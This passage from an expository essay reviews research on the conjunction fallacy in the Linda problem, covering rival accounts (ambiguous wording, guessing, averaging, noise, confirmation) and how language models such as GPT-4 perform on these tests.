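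Hertwig concluded that the ambiguity of "and" explained the second experiment but mattered less in the others. He pointed out that the five fillers lowered the estimate for "bank tellers" from 21.4 to 14.3 but barely changed the estimate for "and are". He therefore thought a tester could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments refuted the union explanation, though the second surprised him. He suggested that fillers encourage people to compare mental pictures of typical members, whereas people who see one phrase alone pay closer attention to its wording. He admitted that he thought of this only after seeing the results.

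Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), and their results favour Kahneman on the disputed "and". They again found the effect with Linda but not with James, and found no evidence that an ambiguous "and" causes it. FORRT's replication database records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

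Kahneman had also proposed asking people directly which sense of "and" they had in mind, and Hertwig and colleagues later did so. After estimating how many of 100 women were "bank tellers and active feminists", 59 people shaded the group they had meant on a diagram of two overlapping circles. The 45 who shaded the overlap had estimated 10.2 on average, not significantly above the 7.1 that another group gave for "bank tellers". The 14 who shaded both circles had estimated 59.1 on average, so about a quarter of the participants produced the whole effect. But the task included no filler item, and the joint study had already found that the wording mattered most without one. Tentori and Crupi ran two experiments with the same kind of check and reported results that contradict these.

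### Causes, conditions and a reminder

The temporal and conditional senses matter more for items like the one about Texas, where one event could cause the other. Hertwig and colleagues gave 80 students in Berlin a German version, and 64 (80%) chose the conjunction as more probable. The students then picked the paraphrase closest to how they understood it: plain "and", "and then", "and therefore", or a statement that the tax rise was the cause. Of the 64 who made the error, 35 picked one of the last three, while 14 of the other 16 picked plain "and".

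In the same data, students who preferred another paraphrase to plain "and" made the error more often (35 of 37, or 95%) than those who preferred plain "and" (29 of 43, or 67%). Hertwig and colleagues accept that some of the 29 who broke the conjunction rule despite preferring plain "and" may have made a real error of reasoning.

The other paraphrases also do little to excuse the error. "The tax rises and therefore smoking falls" is true only if the tax rises and smoking falls, so it can't be more probable than "smoking falls". The same is true of "and then". Only a conditional, "*if* the tax rises, smoking will fall", can be more probable, and none of the paraphrases was a conditional.

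To test the conditional sense, Hertwig and colleagues asked 49 students for the probability of the conjunction and another 49 for the probability that smoking would fall if the tax rose. The averages were 26.1% and 27%. On a second item, about dental insurance, they were 59.6% and 59.1%. The students who saw the conjunction seem to have judged the conditional, but the similar averages don't establish why. They may have taken the question to mean the conditional, or they may have understood the question and judged the conjunction by the strength of the causal link.

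Tentori and colleagues had argued that someone who uses a conditional probability in this way commits the fallacy, whatever the reason. Hertwig and colleagues replied that a causal understanding of "and" is reasonable, and that testers are responsible for making themselves clear. They disagree partly about what counts as a fallacy. For deciding between the reasoning-flaw and intent readings, it matters whether the respondent would have answered differently if the tester had made the sense of "and" explicit.

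Bonini and colleagues had tried to do so in their betting experiment. Next to each conjunction, they put a reminder that both events must happen for the bettor to win. This rules out the union sense and makes a conditional sense hard to maintain, because a bet on "if the tax rises" would normally be called off if the tax stayed the same. Many people still backed the conjunctions. Hertwig and colleagues object that no group placed the same bets without the reminder, so nobody can tell how many errors it prevented. The objection is fair, but it concerns the size of the reminder's effect, and the remaining errors still need another explanation. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* adds that Crandall and Greenfield (1986) trained people to tell true conjunctions from other uses of "and", and that the error persisted after the training.

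### Rewording the question for a language model

A tester can make the same changes in a prompt, though Binz and Schulz didn't do so with GPT-3. Replacing "probable" with "plausible" would give a useful baseline. If a model picks the conjunction for "plausible" and "bank teller" for "probable", it is treating the two words differently, as it should. If it picks the conjunction for both, the result is as hard to interpret as Macdonald and Gilhooly's, since it is expected under either reading.

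A prompt that asks for counts needs a large enough total. In the running example, the right answers out of 100 women are 5 and 4, and a model that tends to give round numbers might answer 5 for both, which would hide the error. Out of 10,000 women, the right answers are 500 and 400. To make "and" explicit, the prompt can list the two claims about Linda separately and ask for the probability that both are true.

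A bet is a weaker control for a model than for a person. For people, the payoff defines what counts as a good answer, and the money gives them a reason to look for it. A model has nothing to win or lose, so the bet only defines the good answer. The model may also treat the bet as part of a story and give the choice a typical bettor would make, which could well be the conjunction. A switch to "bank teller" under a bet would still be informative, but continued errors would be less informative than they are in people playing for money.

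An explicit scoring rule gives a sharper definition. The tester asks for a probability *r* for each statement and announces a penalty of (*r* − 1)² if the statement turns out to be true and *r*² if it turns out to be false. If the respondent believes that the statement has a probability of *p*, the penalty to expect is:

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, so the best answer is *r* = *p*, and "probability" can no longer mean "plausibility". Someone who believes that Linda has a 0.05 probability of being a feminist bank teller, but reports 0.8 because the description suits her, should expect an extra penalty of 0.75², or about 0.56.

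The rule also makes every conjunction error costly, whatever the truth about Linda. Suppose a respondent reports 0.1 for "bank teller" and 0.3 for the conjunction. Reporting the average, 0.2, for both would have been better in every case:

| What turns out to be true | Total penalty for 0.1 and 0.3 | Total penalty for 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linda is a feminist bank teller | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist | 0.90 | 0.68 |
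| Linda isn't a bank teller | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Linda is fictitious, so calculating real penalties requires statements that someone can check, such as claims about future events or about a person drawn at random from a survey. A model loses nothing if the prompt only states the rule, but the formula still determines the best answer. A developer could also train the model on its penalties so that they affect its later answers. The rule is less useful when the probabilities are close, because swapping 0.05 and 0.04 adds only 0.0002 to the expected penalty. A formula also makes the prompt look like a mathematics exercise, so, like other rewordings, it may also improve the model's reasoning.

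## Choosing the more informative answer instead of the more probable one

A scoring rule rewards only accurate probabilities, but in conversation people usually want answers that are informative too. If someone asks when the train leaves, "some time today" is almost certainly true but unhelpful, while "around four" is useful even though it may be wrong. A respondent could apply the same preference to the Linda problem. They would understand "bank teller", "probable" and "and" just as the tester does, but choose the statement that best balances being true with being specific.

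The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern turn this idea into a theory in *Good Guesses* (2021). Their main example is Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Based on past applicants, he has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, although he will more likely go somewhere else. "Yale or Harvard" is also fine. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, though it is slightly more probable (70%) than "Yale or Harvard" (68%), so evidently probability alone doesn't make a guess good.

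### The value of a guess

Dorst and Mandelkern give the expected value of a guess as:

value = P × J^s

P is the probability that the guess is true. The exponent s is the guess's specificity, the share of the possible complete answers that it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of four schools, so its s is 3/4. J is a number, 1 or higher, that measures how much the guesser cares about specificity. A false guess is worth 0. A true guess is worth 1 if it rules out nothing and almost J if it rules out almost everything. When J is 1, specificity adds no value, so the most probable guess is best. For Latif, "Yale or Harvard" is the best guess when J is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" is best when J is above 10.25.

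For Linda there are four complete answers, since she may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist. "Bank teller" rules out two of them (s = 1/2) and the conjunction rules out three (s = 3/4). With the probabilities used so far, 0.05 and 0.04, the conjunction is the better guess when:

0.04 × J^(3/4) > 0.05 × J^(1/2)

This simplifies to J^(1/4) > 1.25, so J must exceed 1.25⁴, or about 2.44.

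| J | Value of "bank teller" | Value of "bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| 2.44 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

That is a modest weight. Anyone who would answer "Yale or Harvard" about Latif, rather than add Stanford to be safer, has a J of at least 2.80. If they judge Linda the same way, they should choose the conjunction.

Neither statement is a good guess about Linda. "A feminist and not a bank teller" would be a better guess, because it is just as specific as the conjunction and has a probability of 0.76 if her job makes no difference to her politics. But it isn't one of the options, and Dorst and Mandelkern claim only that the conjunction is the better of two poor guesses.

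As with the exclusive reading of "bank teller", the result depends on how likely the added event is, given the first. Here, though, the threshold depends on J instead of being fixed at 0.5. It is 0.8 when J is 2.44, 0.67 when J is 5, and 0.5 only when J reaches 16. The probability that the bank teller was once arrested at a demonstration is 0.2, so J would have to exceed 625, and a reasonable preference for specific answers could hardly explain choosing that conjunction.

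### What the theory explains and where it strains

The theory can explain why adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the short option didn't eliminate the error, since the rewording doesn't change how specific that option is. It also predicts more errors as the added event becomes more likely. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a 2012 experiment in which Tentori and Crupi varied how many of a lottery's 100 tickets a man called Mark held. The more tickets he had, the more people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". The next section describes a harder test of the same prediction, an experiment about a violinist.

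People make the conjunction error even when the two events are unrelated. In a 1986 experiment by Yates and Carlson, 56% of people made it when judging a tax rise in Michigan and an Academy Award for the actress Bo Derek. This result is hard to explain as judgement by resemblance, because there is no character for the longer statement to resemble.

Numerical estimates are harder to explain this way. Dorst and Mandelkern expect fewer errors when people estimate how many of 100 women fit a description, because "20" is no more specific an answer than "10". But "5%" is no more specific than "4%" either, so the same argument should apply to estimates of probability. Yet they also cite as support a study by Tversky and Kahneman in which one group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group gave higher estimates for a California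 earthquake causing such a flood. If asking for a number removes the reward for specificity, something else must have produced that error.

### Other measures of specificity

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, agrees that guessing trades accuracy against specificity but objects to how Dorst and Mandelkern measure specificity. One objection is that there should be a neutral attitude from which all guesses about a fair coin or a fair die look equally good, and their formula has none. The other is that the ranking of two guesses shouldn't depend on how finely the guesser divides the remaining possibilities. Suppose Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament and Phil Mickelson 1%. On Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, "Woods or Mickelson" ranks above "Woods" if enough other players share the last 1%.

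The same weakness appears in the Linda problem. If the respondent thinks of eight possible jobs instead of "bank teller or not", there are 16 complete answers. "Bank teller" then rules out 14 of them and the conjunction rules out 15, so they are nearly equally specific, and the conjunction scores higher only if J exceeds 35. Skipper replaces the share ruled out with the natural logarithm of the number of complete answers divided by the number that the guess leaves open. On that measure, the conjunction scores higher when J is above about 1.38, however many jobs the respondent has in mind. Skipper's neutral value of J is about 2.72, so even someone who leans towards caution could prefer the conjunction.

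Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, use a rule instead of a formula for value. They allow a guess unless another is more probable and at least as specific, or more specific and at least as probable. If the two Linda statements are the only candidates, the rule allows both, since the conjunction is more specific and the single statement is more probable. But it can't explain why most people choose the conjunction.

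### Guesses as summaries of what someone believes

Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) explain the preference for specific answers differently in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*. They propose that a guess is a compressed report of everything the speaker thinks might happen. Someone who hears the guess "red or green" infers that red and green are each more likely than the colours left out. A good guess lets the listener reconstruct probabilities close to the speaker's own.

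In the main test, 64 people looked at boxes of 12 balls in four colours and completed the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be" with as many colours as they liked. Naming all four guaranteed a correct answer, but this was the most common choice only when the colours were equally frequent. For a box with nine balls of one colour, almost everyone named just that colour. A model that favoured the most probable guess matched the results poorly (a correlation of 0.43), while Dorst and Mandelkern's formula reached 0.93 and the compression model 0.96.

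The two better models, the trade-off formula and the compression model, make different predictions for a box with five red balls, three blue, three yellow and one green. The trade-off formula favours naming two colours, but participants in *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) mostly named either one or three. Quillien explains that "red or blue" would wrongly suggest that blue is more likely than yellow. However, the trade-off formula fitted more individual participants (27) than the compression model did (15).

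The best-fitting J in this test was 3.01, which is above the 2.44 needed for Linda. But the fitted model also exaggerated the differences between the colours' probabilities, so this figure can't be applied directly to Linda. When Quillien and colleagues instead asked 77 other people to rate ready-made guesses, about half rated them mainly by probability, and the best-fitting J for each group was 1. This rating task is closer to the Linda problem, which also presents ready-made statements, but it gives much weaker support for the trade-off.

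In another of their experiments, participants knew the right answer and judged which of two guesses was better. When the question was how many members the United Nations has (193), 76% preferred the wrong guess "165 to 185" to the correct guess "40 to 300". This preference for specificity is stronger than Dorst and Mandelkern's theory allows, because under that theory any true guess is worth more than any false one.

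In the Linda problem, the compression model favours the conjunction because "bank teller" suggests that two unlikely possibilities are likely, while the conjunction suggests this of only one. Quillien and colleagues distinguish this from the exclusive reading because, in their account, "bank teller" leaves the listener thinking that a feminist teller and a non-feminist teller are equally likely.

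The model seems to favor the conjunction in too many cases. With the paper's settings, the conjunction is the better summary whenever the probability of being a bank teller without the added trait is below about 0.26. That includes the teller who was once arrested, and almost any other trait added to an unlikely job. It also includes the version with no character sketch, in which almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula handles that version better, because without the sketch a bank teller is much less likely to be a feminist.

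### A different question, or a mistake about this one?

Tversky and Kahneman considered this kind of explanation in 1983, but thought it unlikely that people would take a request to rank statements by probability as a request to rank them by informational value. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that people constantly weigh up guesses, and that questions such as "What's most likely?" are a normal way to ask for a guess.

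If respondents hear the question as a request for their best guess, the account is a version of the intent reading. Dorst and Mandelkern leave open whether "likely" can mean "a good guess", in which case the answer contains no mistake. The word might instead always refer to probability, while listeners sensibly assume that the speaker wants a guess.

But someone can also know that the tester wants a probability and still judge the statements as guesses out of habit. Quillien and colleagues describe the error this way, as a useful ability applied to the wrong task. That is still a reasoning flaw. If the account is right, some people must make this error, because many bet on the conjunction even though a bet pays nothing extra for a specific answer. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that such bets show poor conscious reasoning about probability.

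The same distinction applies to language models. If a model picks the conjunction when a prompt asks for its best guess about Linda, but "bank teller" when the prompt says that only truth counts, it is adjusting to what the asker wants. If it picks the conjunction both times, it favors specific answers even when only truth counts.

### Dorst's argument from GPT-4

In 2023, Dorst used language models to defend human rationality. Dorst gave GPT-4, then among the most capable models, several classic tests of human judgement. It recognised the standard Linda problem but chose the conjunction when Dorst changed the case slightly. It was overconfident about which of two American cities was larger, averaging 73% confidence but getting 53% of its answers right. When it made up coin tosses, it switched between heads and tails about 61% of the time instead of 50%.

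Psychologists had long taken such errors as evidence that people don't reason probabilistically about uncertainty. Dorst argued that GPT-4 certainly works probabilistically and is highly optimised, so a system of that kind can make these errors. The cautious conclusion was that the errors are only weak evidence against probabilistic reasoning in people. A bolder one was that they may be signs of a well-designed mind.

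Critics answered that GPT-4 learned to imitate human text, so it would reproduce human errors. Dorst replied that if it only imitated people, it would be about as clever as an average internet user, but it did much better than most people on difficult exams. Its training text also contained many correct solutions to the Linda problem, so the critics still had to explain why it learned to answer exam questions correctly but not this one.

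Another objection was that GPT-4 has no single view, because it can write in the voices of many different speakers, some better at probability than others. Dorst accepted that a prompt can change the speaker, but pointed out that GPT-4 behaves consistently when the prompt gives it no role. This default behavior was well above average in other respects, so its errors still needed explaining.

These replies leave a gap in the cautious conclusion. The argument depends on GPT-4 holding consistent probabilities about Linda's job and politics. GPT-4 is probabilistic in that it computes a probability for each possible next word, but a program could predict words well this way even if those words express confused beliefs.

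Results from newer models also weaken the premise that a highly capable system makes these errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable than GPT-4, made none on direct tests of the conjunction rule. If the errors disappear as models improve, they look less like a by-product of good design. But some models still make them. On the edited question that Jev always got wrong, Imperatrice and colleagues reversed the order of the options for half of the 500 attempts. Jev still gave the correct option an average probability of only 2% to 3%, so neither the order nor random variation explains its choice.

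Better evidence now supports the objection about many speakers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's answers with those of models standing in for human participants. People gave "bank teller" an average rating of 2.43 and the conjunction 3.38. DeepSeek V4-Flash gave them 2.46 and 4.72, a gap more than twice as large. A model playing a typical person *should* make the error, so its answers are weak evidence of how it judges probability when it isn't playing anyone.

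### Does training for helpfulness reward specific answers?

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant by training it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's replies, and the developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. If those people prefer specific replies, this training could act like a higher J. Dorst noted that GPT-4 became more useful with human feedback, which would fit the idea that conjunction errors come from useful habits of communication.

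Some people who rate replies are instructed to prefer specific ones. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports such instructions for conversational systems and for factual questions, where they also apply to models acting as judges. This preference can reduce accuracy. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a model's uncertain claims in vaguer terms. This made answers to two sets of factual questions more accurate, so the original answers must often have been more specific than the model's knowledge justified.

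Rewarding specificity need not encourage rash guesses if wrong answers are penalized. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) scores answers about dates and places by giving correct answers up to 1 point, depending on how informative they are, deducting 1 point for wrong answers and giving 0 for no answer. Under that scheme, declining to answer would be the best response to the Linda problem, since both statements are at least 95% likely to be false. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula doesn't penalize false guesses, which makes specific guesses more attractive.

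None of this shows that helpfulness training causes conjunction errors. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of base and tuned models, tested three other biases, including the certainty effect, a preference for a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. Each model's score was how much more often it chose the sure option than an equivalent option in a version where both carried risk. The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor 0.24, and one also trained with human feedback 0.67. Tuning raised the score of Mistral, an open-weight model, from 0.03 to 0.29.

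A low score doesn't necessarily mean sound reasoning, because a base model that answered at random would also score about zero. The researchers also had to test the two kinds of model differently. Tuned models wrote out their choice, while for base models the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer.

A later study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), found a smaller role for tuning. The researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, repeated the training with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Tuning also didn't always increase bias. OLMo's score for the certainty effect fell from 0.00 to −0.13, a slight lean in the opposite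 direction.

Those are overall patterns, and conjunction errors could behave differently. Researchers could test this directly by giving a base model and its tuned version the same unfamiliar Linda-style questions, some with a likely added event and some with an unlikely one. If tuning raises the weight on specificity, the tuned version should make more errors than the base model when the added event is likely, but few when it is as improbable as the arrest. An increase in both cases would need another explanation.

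## How a judgement of probability itself can go wrong

If a respondent takes every word as the tester meant it, cares only about which statement is true, and still picks the conjunction, the mistake must lie in the judgement of probability. Psychologists have several accounts of how this happens. All of them can explain the Linda result, so the useful evidence comes from questions on which they predict different errors.

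### Judging by resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman called their explanation representativeness. People compare Linda with their picture of a typical bank teller and a typical feminist bank teller, and report the degree of resemblance as a probability. Resemblance doesn't obey the conjunction rule, because a detail that shrinks a group can also make its typical member look more like Linda. The account predicts an error whenever the added detail increases the resemblance.

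Critics complained that the representativeness account doesn't specify what makes one thing representative of another, or how often errors should occur. Two experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991), which Costello and Watts (2016) review in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, are stronger evidence against it. In one, people judged the hair colour and number of eyes of aliens on imaginary planets. Nobody has a picture of a typical alien from an invented planet, yet errors were as frequent as on Linda-type questions whose component events had the same probabilities. The other experiment joined statements about two people, for instance that Linda is a feminist and that Bill, an unimaginative man who was good at mathematics in another of Tversky and Kahneman's sketches, plays jazz as a hobby. No single person could resemble that conjunction, but the error was just as common.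 People can therefore make the error without relying on resemblance, though resemblance may still contribute to it in the original problem.

### Averaging the two probabilities

In the experiment with Linda and Bill, the error rate depended only on how probable the two component events were. That suggests a simpler mistake. To combine two probabilities, people may take something like their average, when they should multiply the first by the probability of the second given the first. In the version by Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues (2009), the less probable event gets more weight:

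estimate of "A and B" = β × (lower probability) + (1 − β) × (higher probability)

Here β lies between 0.5 and 1. If Linda has a 0.05 probability of being a bank teller and a 0.8 probability of being a feminist, and β is 0.8, the estimate that she is both is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, while the right answer is 0.04.

An average of two unequal numbers is always above the lower one, so averaging produces an error on every conjunction unless the two events are equally probable. Nilsson and colleagues added random variation, which sometimes pushes the estimate below the lower probability. But if the variation is as likely to push the estimate up as down, the error rate should never fall below 50%, and it often does. Fisk and Pidgeon (1996) found average error rates of 61% when one event was likely and the other unlikely, 37% when both were likely and 30% when both were unlikely. For one pair of unlikely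 events, the rate was under 7%.

Averaging also ignores any connection between the events. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58% of people thought it more probable that Mr F. had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The rate was 29% when the longer option instead said that Mr F. had had a heart attack and that Mr G., an unrelated man, was over 55. An averaging rule gives the same estimate for both versions because their component probabilities were the same.

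### Random noise in a sound procedure

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people use the right procedure and carry it out unreliably. To estimate the probability of an event, a person recalls a number of episodes, counts those that contain the event and divides by the total. With some probability *d*, the person misreads an episode, counting a miss as a hit or a hit as a miss. If the true probability is P, correctly read hits make up a share (1 − *d*) × P of the episodes, and misread misses add *d* × (1 − P). Adding the two gives:

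expected estimate = (1 − 2*d*) × P + *d*

With *d* at 0.25, the average estimate for "bank teller" is 0.275 instead of 0.05, and the average for the conjunction is 0.270 instead of 0.04. The noise pulls both averages towards 0.5 and halves the gap between them to 0.005. If the person recalls 100 episodes, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.043, which is much larger than the gap. If the misreadings are also independent, the conjunction gets the higher estimate in about 43% of attempts and ties in another 7%.

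But the average estimate for the conjunction still doesn't exceed the average for either event alone, so the error rate can approach 50% but never pass it. That limit is well below the 85% of people who chose the conjunction when they saw only the two Linda statements. Costello and Watts answered that better-controlled experiments usually give rates of around 50% or lower. Their answer doesn't resolve the problem, because Fisk and Pidgeon found an average rate of 61% over many pairs of events.

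In their later paper, Costello and Watts therefore add slightly more noise for conjunctions, reasoning that checking an episode for two things gives more chances for error than checking it for one. If *d* is 0.25 for "bank teller" and 0.27 for the conjunction, the expected estimates are 0.275 and 0.288, and the conjunction now gets the higher estimate more than half the time. The revised model came within 3.9 percentage points, on average, of Fisk and Pidgeon's error rates, partly because Costello and Watts set the underlying probability of each conjunction to whatever value fitted best. Even so, for the pair with the highest error rate, 83.9%, the model reached only 65.7%.

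There is some independent evidence for the extra noise: when people estimated the make-up of sets of coloured shapes they had just seen, their answers about conjunctions ("red square") varied more and were further from the truth than their answers about single features. Averaging many attempts would cancel the original kind of noise, but with the extra noise the average itself breaks the conjunction rule. Crupi and Tentori (2016) point out in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* that a judgement systematically distorted by noise is still biased, however rational the procedure behind it.

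The best argument for the noise account comes from combining several answers. Probability theory requires that:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In the original model, noise adds *d* to each of the four terms and shrinks them all by the same factor, so its effects cancel and the total should still average zero. Costello and Watts tested this by asking 83 people about Irish weather, such as how likely a random day was to be cold, windy, both, or at least one of the two. The total averaged −0.007. The noise doesn't cancel in other combinations, such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A). This is also zero under probability theory, but noise adds *d* twice and subtracts it once, so the model predicts an average of *d*.

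The zero is less decisive than it looks, because averaging can produce it too. If people estimate "A or B" with the weights swapped, so that the higher probability counts for more, their estimates for "and" and "or" add up to exactly P(A) + P(B). A better test is whether noisier people make more conjunction errors or fewer. On the averaging account they should make fewer, because random variation sometimes prevents the error. Costello and Watts found that participants with a higher estimated *d* made more.

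A related theory, the Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), gets similar results without any misreading. The person imagines N cases, finds the event in *k* of them, and allows for the small sample by answering (*k* + *c*) / (N + 2*c*). This is equivalent to starting with no lean either way and adding *c* imaginary cases with the event and *c* without it. On average, the answer equals the noise formula with *d* = *c* / (N + 2*c*). The theory allows people to imagine fewer cases for a conjunction. With *c* at 1, ten cases for "bank teller" give an expected answer of 0.125, and five cases for the conjunction give 0.171. The conjunction gets the higher answer because the added cases pull the estimate from a smaller sample further towards 0.5.

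### Support instead of probability

According to the last account, people judge confirmation when they are asked to judge probability. In philosophy of science, evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007) suggested in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* that sound assessments of confirmation typically guide the mistaken judgements.

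A probability and a change in probability can point in opposite directions. Suppose that, before anyone reads the sketch, a woman of Linda's age has a 0.08 probability of being a bank teller, and that a quarter of such tellers are feminists:

| | Before the sketch | After the sketch | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank teller" | 0.08 | 0.05 | multiplied by about 0.6 |
| "Bank teller and feminist" | 0.02 | 0.04 | multiplied by about 2 |

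The sketch counts against the first statement and in favour of the second, although the first is still more probable. Someone who reports how well the sketch supports each statement will choose the conjunction. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) used the logarithm of the multiplier in the last column to define representativeness, so *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* treats the confirmation account as a precise and more general form of Tversky and Kahneman's account. The confirmation account does not require a typical member, and when there is no sketch, the support can come from the other conjunct.

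That explains why splitting the events between two people halved the errors about Mr F. but made no difference with Linda and Bill. Mr F.'s heart attack makes it more likely that he is over 55 but has no bearing on Mr G.'s age. The support for "feminist", by contrast, comes from Linda's own sketch, so it is just as strong when the rest of the sentence is about Bill.

People also seem to be better at judging support than probability. Tentori and colleagues (2016) surveyed 200 students at University College London on topics such as driving licences and cigars to get the true frequencies. They then asked other students there how probable each fact was for a male or a female student, and how much knowing the student's sex supported it. These students answered twice, 7 to 10 days apart. Their judgements of support were more accurate and more stable than their judgements of probability. The judgements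 of support also predicted the direction of their errors about probability.

### The violinist and the Swiss

With Linda, the added event is both probable and well supported, so the problem can't show which property matters. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) separated the two. In one experiment, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance, and chose the most probable of three statements:

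- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants judged that the violin degree is stronger evidence that O. gives music lessons than that O. owns an umbrella. But they judged O. more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since nearly everyone owns one. Of the participants who wrongly chose a conjunction, 83% chose the one with music lessons and 17% the one with the umbrella.

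Another experiment dropped the background evidence. Participants chose the most probable of three statements: M. is Swiss, M. is Swiss and can ski, or M. is Swiss and has a driving licence. Being Swiss is stronger evidence that someone can ski than that they have a driving licence, but participants thought a Swiss person more likely to have the licence. Of the wrong answers, 79% were the skiing conjunction and 21% the licence conjunction. These percentages don't show how many participants answered wrongly.

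Averaging predicts the reverse, since the more probable added event gives the higher average. Equal noise in the judgements doesn't predict the observed pattern either. Suppose that 1 violin graduate in 100 is an expert mountaineer, and that 95% of those mountaineers own an umbrella while 60% give music lessons. The two conjunctions then have probabilities of 0.0095 and 0.006. If people judge both equally noisily, errors should split almost evenly, with slightly more for the umbrella. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) report in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* that Costello and Watts have since shown that their model can produce the observed pattern under certain circumstances, and that it predicts error rates better than the confirmation account. But on their formula, the conjunction with music lessons can produce clearly more errors only if people judge it more noisily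 than the one with the umbrella, and it isn't obvious why they would.

The exclusive reading fails here as well. It could explain why people avoid the short option, which they might take to mean a mountaineer who neither gives lessons nor owns an umbrella. But it doesn't explain why they prefer the lessons to the umbrella, since the conjunction with the umbrella is more probable. A loose reading of "probable" is still possible, because someone who took the word to mean "supported by what you have just told me" would choose the music lessons without misjudging anything. The experiment shows which quantity people report, but not whether they think the tester asked for it. People also make errors in bets, where they are paid only if the option they choose is true, which suggests that not all of them think so.

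In Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guesses, the better guess depends on which distinctions the respondent cares about. If music lessons and umbrellas both matter to the respondent, the two conjunctions are equally specific, and the more probable one, which mentions the umbrella, should be the better guess. But someone who has heard about a violin degree isn't wondering about umbrellas. If umbrellas don't matter, mentioning one makes the guess less probable and no more informative, so the conjunction with music lessons can be the better guess.

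Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and Mascarenhas (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy: confirmation or relevance?*, argue that the design was flawed because the well-supported event was also the one that fitted the topic of conversation, so relevance could have produced the difference. In two experiments, they made an added event relevant without changing its probability or its support, and conjunction errors became more common. Relevance therefore has an effect of its own, though support may have one too.

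*The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory* (Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes another experiment in the 2013 series that is less open to this objection. The evidence was that a woman is Russian, and the first event was that she lives in New York. The two added events were that she is an interpreter and that she isn't. Both bear on the same question, so people can't have preferred "interpreter" because the alternative was on an irrelevant topic. A defender of the guessing theory could still reply that people wonder what her job is, and that "interpreter" rules out every other job while "not an interpreter" rules out only one.

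Busemeyer and colleagues' own explanation uses mathematics from quantum theory. They propose that people can't consider some pairs of ideas together, such as jobs and ideologies, so they judge them one at a time, and the first judgement changes the state of mind in which they make the second. In their worked example, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.07 when people judge it alone. If they first decide that she is a feminist (0.84), the probability that she is a bank teller rises to 0.35, and multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.29 that she is both. The model can also reproduce the violinist result, but Busemeyer and colleagues chose its parameters to fit findings they already knew, and they accept that it needs more assumptions than the confirmation account.

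Support predicts errors less well than the violinist result might suggest. Fisk and colleagues had 80 people estimate probabilities in five scenarios and rate how strongly the added event was supported. People who rated the support as stronger were significantly more likely to make the error in the two scenarios without background evidence, which linked age to heart attacks and to athletics, but not in the violinist, Linda and Bill scenarios. The study tested whether more support brings more errors, but it didn't include an unsupported event like the umbrella. A supported event could therefore still lead to more errors than an unsupported one, even if the degree of support hardly matters.

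### An error without language?

An animal that made the same mistake could not be misreading "and" or "probable". In *The conjunction fallacy in rats*, González, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) trained rats to press a lever for food. One sound meant food only when a light came on with it, and another meant food only when the light stayed off. The researchers then covered the bulb, so the rats could hear the sound but not see whether the light was on. The rats responded as if the light was on. In a second experiment, the sound occurred alone in 50%, 70% or 90% of training trials. Only the 90% group avoided the error at first, and it also made the error after more training.

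Unlike the Linda problem, the rats' task involved two mutually exclusive cases, "sound and light" and "sound and no light", and no law of probability forbids thinking the first more likely. A rat that expects the light after hearing the sound alone 70% of the time has misjudged a frequency, but it hasn't ranked a conjunction above one of its conjuncts. Lever presses are also an indirect measure of belief, and a covered bulb may look different to a rat from an unlit one. The experiments make it more plausible that a learner can overestimate combinations without misreading anyone's words, but they don't show that people do so with Linda.

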